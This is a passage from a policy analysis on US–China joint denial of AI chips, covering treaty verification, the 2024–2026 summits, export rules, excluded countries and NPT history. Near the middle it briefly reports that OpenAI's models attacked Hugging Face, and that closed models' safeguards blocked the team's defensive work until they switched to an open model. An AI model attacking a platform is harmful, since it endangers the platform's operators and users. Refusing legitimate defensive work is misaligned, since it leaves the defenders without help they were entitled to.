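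Members could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke intends this to let a member respond if it sees an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. But Finke does not ask a departing state to give up its own chips, and by Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass their training ceiling in under three hours. The other members might therefore get only four months' warning before a departing state exceeded that ceiling.

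The United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea invoked one to leave the NPT. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause from a US–China treaty altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. So the better the United States and China are at keeping chips from third parties, the more firmly they can bind themselves.

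### Could anyone check?

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a halt would be toothless if nobody could verify it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty, accept this. They assume that Washington and Beijing will each suspect the other of hiding chips, so their draft doesn't rely on voluntary declarations.

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, but their treaty applies to clusters of 16 or more. To find small clusters, they rely on governments to search their own territory using sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, who would get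 asylum abroad. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government would be best placed to find those chips but would have the least to gain from reporting them.

Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often do these checks in the meantime. They could count chips and install cameras, or repeat a sample of the declared computations in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the cables so that, for example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, which is enough to send text answers to users but too slow for efficient training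 across many groups.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the limits eventually be built into the chips themselves, but they say the hardware is not ready. Under the draft treaty, if no method gave enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

This is a good answer for large training runs, provided each government admits the other's inspectors. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead, but by the 1990s inspectors were making hundreds of visits under START.

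The ban on research is much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including resident auditors, interviews with researchers and AI systems that review a company's code. But it also cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster that the draft treaty would cover, and Scher calls that quantity "effectively undetectable". Other ideas work only at large scale, which would expose anyone testing them. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

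The treaty depends heavily on this research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a training run small enough to need no permission could produce a model as capable as one trained at the forbidden level when the treaty began. The drafters can therefore answer Hendrycks about today's large training runs, but their answer weakens every year unless the research ban works, and the ban is the part of the treaty that inspectors are least able to check.

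## What Washington and Beijing want and what they have agreed

Neither government has proposed a treaty like these. At summits since 2024, the United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to talk about AI, and that each side should be able to alert the other to a serious AI incident. They have not publicly promised to keep chips from anyone. Several of the reported agreements are known only from one American official's account of what the leaders said.

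### Four summits

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

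That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already meant to keep humans in charge, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so. The declarations are therefore a poor guide to joint denial. A government gives up very little by keeping humans in its own nuclear chain of command, but one that withholds chips loses sales, disappoints friendly countries, and has to worry that its rival will gain both.

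Official talks on AI then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and officials were worried about how criminals might use it. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

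This is probably the closest either government has publicly come to joint denial. But Bessent was talking about models, while the proposals for joint denial are mostly about chips, and chip controls do little against someone who already has a finished model.

Neither government's official account included Bessent's aim. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covered aircraft, soybeans and beef but not AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in remarks published by Xinhua as *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of human progress and the common welfare but did not mention non-state actors or chips.

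The same summit gives a reason to be careful with one government's account of a shared goal. The White House said the two presidents had confirmed their goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. The Chinese account did not mention this, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), which compared the two.

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but according to China's commerce ministry, the first round took place only in September, when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. This time the written accounts agree on the essentials. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks by November. The White House fact sheet,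 quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described the purpose of the talks as "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The comparison is apt, and it shows how far the two governments are from jointly denying compute to third parties. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 to avoid an accidental war, and it committed neither of them to keeping the bomb from anyone else.

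In September, both governments said in writing that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. China's mixed record of enforcing UN sanctions is a reason not to rely too heavily on such statements, but on AI the two governments have not even named a third party to restrict.

Trump and Xi described China's position differently on the day they met. Trump wrote online that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's view too. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "is always under human control" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

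They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gave no details. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned there that regulation might slow innovation, and that Xi again called for human control of AI. Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that people must take part in any military decision that relies on AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released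 after the talks.

If Bessent's account is right, the leaders have extended the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to every major military operation. That would limit the two powers themselves, and Washington and Moscow took longer to agree on that half of the Cold War bargain. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| Summit | Beijing's account | Washington's account |
|---|---|---|
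| **November 2024** | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | A dialogue between governments on AI, with no topics given | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet; Bessent, on television, spoke of keeping models from non-state actors |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A channel for AI incidents and another round of talks | The same, plus a claim that both sides would say "super intelligence" |
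| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | AI should stay under human control | Trump warned that regulation might slow innovation; Bessent, on television, spoke of humans in military decisions |

### The American case for talking from a lead

Bessent thinks the talks are happening because the United States is ahead. In May he told CNBC that he did not expect there would be any discussion if China were leading, Lawder reported for Reuters. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Under this plan, China would adopt American rules and have little say in writing them.

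Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, makes a fuller version of the argument, which the news site Domino Theory compared with rival views. He thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He therefore argues that Washington should keep the talks narrow while tightening chip controls, write the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. In a policy memo, Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

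Others think trying to keep the US lead conflicts with holding talks. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the export controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

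Of the three, only Mallaby names something Beijing might accept in return for its cooperation. McGuire's plan requires Beijing to adopt rules it had no part in writing while Washington tightens the controls Beijing most resents. That might work for rules China would want anyway, such as not letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It seems less likely to work for joint denial, because a rival that feels cheated can retaliate by selling compute to third parties.

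### Why some Americans reject Beijing as a partner

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that AI arms control is a trap. They give three main reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank with hawkish views on nuclear policy.

Critics of an agreement give three reasons for opposing it. First, they expect Beijing to cheat. American courts enforce treaties at home, so American companies would obey the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The critics see the same pattern of cheating in Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet arms control. Second, they argue that slowing everyone down would help China, which is behind in the strongest models and in the hardware to run them. Third, they argue that nobody could verify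 compliance. The same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference.

They would have Washington unilaterally deny AI to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and press its allies to comply. The controls would cover chips, cloud access, software and the movement of skilled people.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union cheated. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which Hendrycks cites as a case of great powers keeping dangerous weapons scarce, and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. But it was breaking a limit on its own arsenal, and it did not give the germs to other countries. Its cheating is stronger evidence against mutual caps, such as the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, than against joint denial, because a government that cheats on its own limits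 can still have good reasons not to arm a third party. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss whether the Soviet Union kept the rules on nuclear exports.

Their alternative has a gap too, because it requires Washington to control chips "already in the wild" even though they say that computing power, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They list leaks themselves, including a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They blame lax enforcement, which is plausible, but if Washington can find those chips without China's help, it could presumably find some of them with it.

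Unilateral denial will also work for only a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western hold on the supply chain will weaken by half in five to ten years. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part of their article. As that hold weakens, China will be able to make chips good enough to sell to Iran or anyone else, and American controls on American chips will not stop those sales. Keeping chips from third parties would then require Beijing's agreement.

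In Congress, the doubts do not follow party lines. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks because the two countries face similar threats.

MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the cheating problem with a more modest proposal. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons, and unreliability. Neither side's actions would be conditional on the other's, so neither could be cheated. Red lines might come later, once some trust exists. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source releases.

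The reply works for the exchange they describe but is much less useful for joint denial, which depends on each power refusing sales because it believes the other is refusing them too. Leaving out open models is also a problem for the goal Bessent announced in May. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open source, so the non-state actors Bessent worries about can download them. They are probably right that Beijing would see any pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. But if open models are left out, a promise to keep models from non-state actors would mostly cover American ones, which American companies already guard for their own reasons.

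### What Beijing wants

Official Chinese statements on the talks are short and general, and commit Beijing to little. They say that China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, that both have a duty to improve the governance of AI, and that AI must stay under human control. Before the May summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also called for a "race to the top" on safety.

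Beijing's requests are more concrete. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top demands at the September summit. Scholars at Fudan University had predicted in May that export controls would come up because trade negotiators on both sides were handling AI. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep AI and export controls separate, but the negotiators spend most of their time trading concessions.

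Chinese policy writers say more than officials do, though they do not speak for the government. The newsletter aisafetychina collected several of their essays from the week of the May summit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that AI will spread the means of cyber and biological attack to non-state actors, and thinks a malfunctioning AI system could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. Xiao calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects such as joint exercises and shared testing methods. Months later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) still argued that the two countries could cooperate on practical matters while competing. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes extending the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and includes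 terrorist misuse among the risks China and the United States should assess together.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan sets conditions that conflict with Bessent's plan. Cai writes that China would not accept being absorbed into rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also writes that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and that security must not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. A regime for denying AI to third parties would have to police cloud services and open models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, comes closer to the superpower model, arguing in an essay that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to move the rest of the world towards a workable framework.

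Chinese scholars accept that AI should be kept from terrorists and criminals, and Zheng, in the dialogue with Chan, would restrict what non-state actors can get. Beijing has not said so officially in connection with these talks. There is no sign of agreement on denying AI to whole countries, and in July China launched an organisation to share AI with developing countries, which suggests the opposite aim.

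But Beijing does not object in principle to withholding goods. In 2025, in response to American tariffs, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American industry depends on. It also controls exports of chemicals that drug gangs use to make fentanyl, and in September 2026 the White House welcomed its addition of two more. These controls may be the closest current parallel to joint denial. The chemicals have legitimate buyers, the people being denied them are criminals, and the United States is asking for the controls.

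Washington halved its fentanyl tariffs in late 2025 in exchange for Beijing's promise to act. If AI followed the same pattern, China would help deny compute to third parties in return for something it wanted, and in this area it most wants access to American chips.

### Tighter chip controls in the week of the summit

Earlier in 2026 Washington had been loosening its export controls on chips a little. A January rule in the Federal Register made licences easier to get for some chips, provided that shipments of a product to China stayed below half of what American customers received. By May the government had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. According to Bessent, few orders followed because China is trying to build its own chips.

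On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close the route that had let Chinese firms rent American chips in foreign data centres. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explain how it works:

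- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.
- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file reports.
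- Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The summit went ahead, and the two sides still discussed AI. This is some evidence for McGuire's view that tighter controls need not end the talks. But a few weeks is a short test, and Beijing may yet demand more in return for cooperating.

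The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent is also Washington's main voice in the AI talks with Beijing. A week before the summit, he told an audience in New York that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

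The rule is a working example of denying AI compute to third parties, but Washington is acting alone, and the five countries are on the list mainly because their data centres might serve China. The arms-embargo group at the centre of the rule includes China, Iran and North Korea, so American export law puts China in the same category as states it would be helping to deny compute.

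## The case of the countries that would be shut out

The United States and China control about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. If they agreed to ration it, about 190 other governments would be subject to rules they did not write, for a technology that most of them want for ordinary purposes such as translation and medical diagnosis. Nearly all of these governments belong to the NPT, and their complaints about it are a fair guide to how they would receive a similar agreement on compute.

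### What the NPT offered in return

Most of the NPT's members renounced the bomb in return for two promises. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members that have the technology to share it, especially with developing countries. In Article VI, the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), a critical essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, traces Article VI to a common view at the time that countries without the bomb would not renounce it for ever while others kept theirs.

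Article IV brought reactors, training and medical isotopes to many members. Article VI, on disarmament, brought little for two decades. The world's stockpile grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, before falling to roughly 12,000 today. The essay concedes that nobody could have expected much during the Cold War, because neither superpower would disarm without proof that the other had, and only something close to a world government could have provided it. Governments without the bomb still resented the lack of progress. Many sent no one to the treaty's early review conferences, and those that came accused the nuclear powers of duplicity. The 1980 conference ended without a final declaration because of disagreement over disarmament.

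These governments had one strong source of leverage, because the treaty was due to lapse after 25 years unless its members renewed it. In 1995 they could have extended it for a short period, or refused to extend it until the nuclear powers began to disarm. They extended it indefinitely, without a vote. The political scientist Richard Betts later described the result as "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so". Negotiators for the countries excluded from AI compute would presumably remember 1995 and insist on a fixed term, like the five years that Finke recommends for other reasons.

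### India's refusal

India wanted a nonproliferation treaty but rejected the final one. In 1965 it helped write the UN principles for the negotiations, which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The resulting treaty banned the spread of nuclear weapons but put no limit on existing arsenals, so India declined to sign.

India also had a more specific reason to reject the treaty. China had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The treaty's 1967 cut-off would have barred India from having the bomb while letting China keep its own, and no great power would firmly promise to protect India. India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

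"Nuclear apartheid" became the usual shorthand for the Indian complaint. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, used it in the title of a 1998 Foreign Affairs essay, published after India had tested nuclear weapons again. He argued that the 1995 extension had made the division of the world permanent, and that Western governments that trusted nuclear deterrence for themselves had no good reason to call it dangerous in Indian hands.

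The charge is partly fair, because the treaty does sort countries into two classes, using a cutoff date that suited the five that already had nuclear weapons. But its members chose to join, if sometimes under pressure, and Singh was mostly defending India's right to a place in the privileged class. India has since got much of what it wanted because it was too important to leave out, which a small country with the same grievance could not have managed. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell India reactors and fuel, although India had never signed the treaty.

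### Pakistan's warning and China's offer

In September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that AI measures pursued for safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls, or on any rules that favour a few top models over open ones.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke at the same meeting, and part of Dar's speech was aimed at the idea of pacing frontier AI development, which American AI companies have taken up. Dar argued that a safety agenda could turn into "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Dar also called for guardrails and human control, and named attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state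 actors as a threat that AI makes worse. But Dar objected to leaving the decisions to "a handful of companies or capitals" when everyone bears the risk.

Pakistan is awkwardly placed to argue this case, since it built its own bomb outside the NPT and A. Q. Khan, who had led its enrichment work, sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But its government shares the fear of non-state actors and objects only to who decides, so a broader forum might win it over. Dar asked for open forums under the UN, with every country taking part.

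Dar also praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Pakistan helped to found. China launched it in Shanghai in July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO sits outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. A spokesman said at the Chinese foreign ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was leading the way in ratifying the agreement.

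WAICO has so far offered its members less than its size suggests. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes aims such as cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, but contains no promise of chips. China is itself short of advanced chips. It can give away open-weight models, which it presents as a public good, and training. Around the launch, it offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS.

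Even so, the organisation makes joint denial harder for Beijing. Iran signed on 31 July, according to a notice on Fudan University's website (2026), so China has promised to cooperate on AI with a government that would be near the top of any American list of countries to deny. China is also sensitive to accusations of great-power dealing. After Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, a Turkish reporter asked whether such meetings would weaken the institutions where other countries have a seat. The spokesman replied that all countries are equal, big or small, and that China seeks no sphere of influence, according to the ministry's transcript of 23 November. A pact with Washington to ration compute would be hard to reconcile with that answer.

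### How India, Brazil and the Emirates have gone after chips

India's worry about access to American computers predates AI chips. In the 1980s it asked to buy a Cray supercomputer, and the Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to Moscow. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered model, and two years later Washington had the same argument over Brazil and Israel, as The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts.

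The January 2025 rule that capped American chip exports to most of the world revived the worry. It put India in a middle tier with a limit of about 50,000 chips and barred big cloud companies from placing more than 7 percent of their global AI capacity in any one country in that tier, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). Washington soon dropped the rule, but Indian planners had seen how quickly their supply could shrink.

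India responded by moving closer to the United States, its supplier. In February 2026 it reached an interim trade deal that mentioned increased trade in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The same month it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, called this an about-turn by Washington, which now offers "trusted partners" the full range of its AI technology. But neither agreement guarantees India any number of chips. Bhandari, of the think tank Carnegie India, wants Washington at least to assure India that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology India has already adopted.

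*Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, sets out what India would lose if the two powers stopped competing. India will not build its AI on Chinese chips, for security reasons, but it can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips. The more suppliers it has, the less any one government can dictate to it. The paper therefore advises India to stay out of any coalition to restrict the release of open models. This advice is not government policy, but it follows naturally from India's position as a large buyer.

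*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), an earlier paper from the Takshashila Institution, helps explain why joint denial would alarm a country like India more than anything Washington does alone. It examined past denial of nuclear, space and computing technology and found that denial works only when several countries together control the supply and the target can neither adapt nor turn to another partner. Today a country that Washington refuses can try Beijing. It would lose that option if the two worked together, which is why supporters like the idea and the main reason everyone else objects to it.

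Brazil has hedged between the United States and China. Its 2024 national AI plan includes a public supercomputer that is meant to be among the world's five most powerful and would need foreign chips. Brazil is a founding member of China's organisation and one of the five countries singled out in Washington's November licence rule.

The United Arab Emirates has gained the most from siding with Washington. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The department's stated reasons included decades of Emirati help against Iran, some of it during that year's American and Israeli strikes, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE was the first Arab country to get this status (Ata, 2026, *Major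 US boost for UAE*).

The excluded countries with money, markets or military value therefore make their own bargains rather than acting as a bloc with the others, and a two-power arrangement would be hardest on those that have nothing to trade.

### Why chips are harder to give up than bombs

A country that joined the NPT gave up nuclear weapons but kept the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, far below bomb grade, and inspectors can measure the difference. Even the peaceful uses were modest, since only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations, which supply about 9 percent of the world's electricity.

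Beneficial and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear technology. The same chips can train a model that helps design a pathogen or one that reads X-rays, so denying them to a country takes away both. *Computing for Power*, from India's World, cites official estimates that AI could add $1.7 trillion to the Indian economy by 2035. Such forecasts tend to be generous, and governments have reason to publish large ones, but no one ever forecast comparable economic gains from nuclear weapons.

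Much of what these countries want is also far from dangerous. In March 2026 the Indian company Sarvam AI released a model trained on the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, using government-backed compute. It is far smaller than frontier models, and it is useful because the leading developers have less reason to build one like it. India's public programme has about 38,000 GPUs for work like this. The head of Yotta, an Indian data centre company that would benefit from higher demand, thinks the country will need millions.

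A columnist in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, plays this down. The columnist argues that India need not worry about making its own AI technology, because it built software exports of $163 billion a year over three decades with almost no part in developing the underlying processors and operating systems. This is a good argument against spending heavily on Indian chips for the sake of pride. It doesn't help the case for denial, because India was able to build that industry only by buying or using what others had invented.

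Denial can also leave a country less safe. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council how OpenAI's models had attacked the platform. His team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to an open Chinese model. A hospital or power company in a country without chips or open models would not have had that alternative.

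How much this matters depends on the scheme. The plan by Hendrycks and his colleagues would require little of Brazil or India beyond paperwork, and Belfield's would hurt only countries without adequate safety laws. The draft by Scher and colleagues would burden outsiders the most, but any country could join under the same training limits as the two powers. Dar's complaint is strongest against a scheme that restricts a broad list of countries while the two powers carry on as before. Nobody has written down such a scheme in full, but the Cold War comparison suggests it.

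### What might take the place of Article IV

The closest thing to an Article IV for AI is the declaration from India's February 2026 summit, which ninety countries endorsed, including the United States, China, Iran, Brazil and the Emirates. The text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, recognises the importance of affordable access to AI resources. Indian officials describe the aim as turning "AI takers" into "AI makers", in the words of The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026). A real equivalent of Article IV would have to bind the suppliers, but the access charter that goes with the declaration is "voluntary and non-binding". No government gave anything up by endorsing it, and no country could rely on it if Washington or Beijing cut off its supply.

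One option is guaranteed cloud access, in which countries that accepted limits on owning chips would get a fixed amount of computing time in monitored data centres abroad. Suppliers would like this because they would keep the chips and could cut off a customer who misused them. Customers would be right to worry about that power. Mittal, also of Carnegie India, warns in *Compute and Its Discontents* that countries without local capacity are open to "sudden restrictions". The IAEA dealt with a similar fear in 2019 by opening a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that members can draw on if politics interrupts their normal supply. Some developing countries had distrusted even that, suspecting that it would become an excuse to stop them enriching uranium themselves. Computing time is harder to guarantee than fuel because it cannot be stored. Suppliers would have to provide it every day, which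 would probably require data centres in several countries and an international body to decide when a supplier may cut someone off.

Sharing open-weight models would avoid the risk of Washington or Beijing cutting off access, because a country can keep any model it has downloaded. Hendrycks and others oppose releasing the strongest models because a release can't be undone, so a compromise would have to separate models that are safe to publish from models that stay on monitored servers. The argument over which models belong in each group would return with each new generation, and the countries receiving the models would want a say in it.

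Benefit sharing means giving the excluded countries some of what AI earns. The best-known proposal, "The Windfall Clause", published by Oxford researchers in 2020, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Companies could sign easily because the promise requires little of them now, but that also makes it hard to trust. Like Article VI, it puts off the difficult part, and governments that remember 1995 would probably ask for chips or computing time up front. China's 5,000 training places are available now, but across the whole developing world they are small compensation for giving up a general-purpose technology.

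### Whether limits on a neighbour would be worth the price

Defenders of the NPT have a good answer to the charge of inequality, which is that most countries joined because the treaty also restricted their neighbours, rather than to get reactors or out of faith in disarmament. Joseph Nye, who ran nonproliferation policy under President Carter, argued in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) that an unequal order could also serve countries without the bomb, because the alternatives would have made nuclear war more likely. He thought this explained why so many had signed.

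The countries that stayed out of the treaty fit this pattern. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and neither joined until they had agreed, in 1991, to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Both joined later that decade. Pakistan said for years that it would sign if India did. India's refusal also fits, because the neighbour it feared most was China, which the treaty allowed to keep its nuclear weapons. This matters for joint denial because, according to one influential theory, enforcing such a regime is practical for great powers only if most countries comply willingly.

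So far, rivalry between neighbours has led countries to seek AI chips rather than forgo them. India joined the American supply group and Pakistan joined the Chinese one. The Emirates got their chips partly by helping against Iran, and Iran signed up in Shanghai three weeks later. A government that sees its neighbour buying chips mostly wants chips too, because computing power is useful whatever the neighbours do, while a bomb is of little use to a country whose rivals have none. It would also be harder to check that a neighbour was going without, since it could rent computing power abroad or download a model.

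The neighbour argument regains some of its force if advanced AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, because every government would then have reason to accept limits in exchange for limits on all the others. But the limits that matter most would be those on the United States and China, which are by far the most likely to build such AI. Nye thought inequality was acceptable only on certain conditions, one of which was that the nuclear powers come to rely less on their weapons. If the United States and China rationed everyone else's chips while racing each other to superintelligence, they would be doing the opposite, and a government in Brasília or Islamabad would get no protection from the danger it was giving up chips to avoid.

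## Why Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together

Some American allies, including Italy and Australia, disliked the treaty in 1968. Washington and Moscow got it through anyway by settling the main terms in private before presenting it to other countries. Ten years earlier, the two had been competing to give other countries nuclear technology, and historians still disagree about why they changed course.

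### Nuclear help for friends in the 1950s

In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that shared civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, traces the programme to a contest for client states. Moscow was shaming the United States in front of countries whose support both wanted. Washington responded with nuclear assistance, and the Soviet Union then tried to offer more. But nuclear skills might make weaker states harder to lead, so the rivals also worked together to create the IAEA, which opened in 1957 and placed safeguards on nuclear aid.

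Some American and Soviet nuclear aid reached weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Moscow went further with China. In October 1957 it promised Beijing a sample bomb and the data to build one, and Soviet engineers helped build an enrichment plant. Moscow cancelled the promise in 1959, as the two governments fell out, and withdrew its experts the next year. China finished the work itself and tested a bomb in October 1964.

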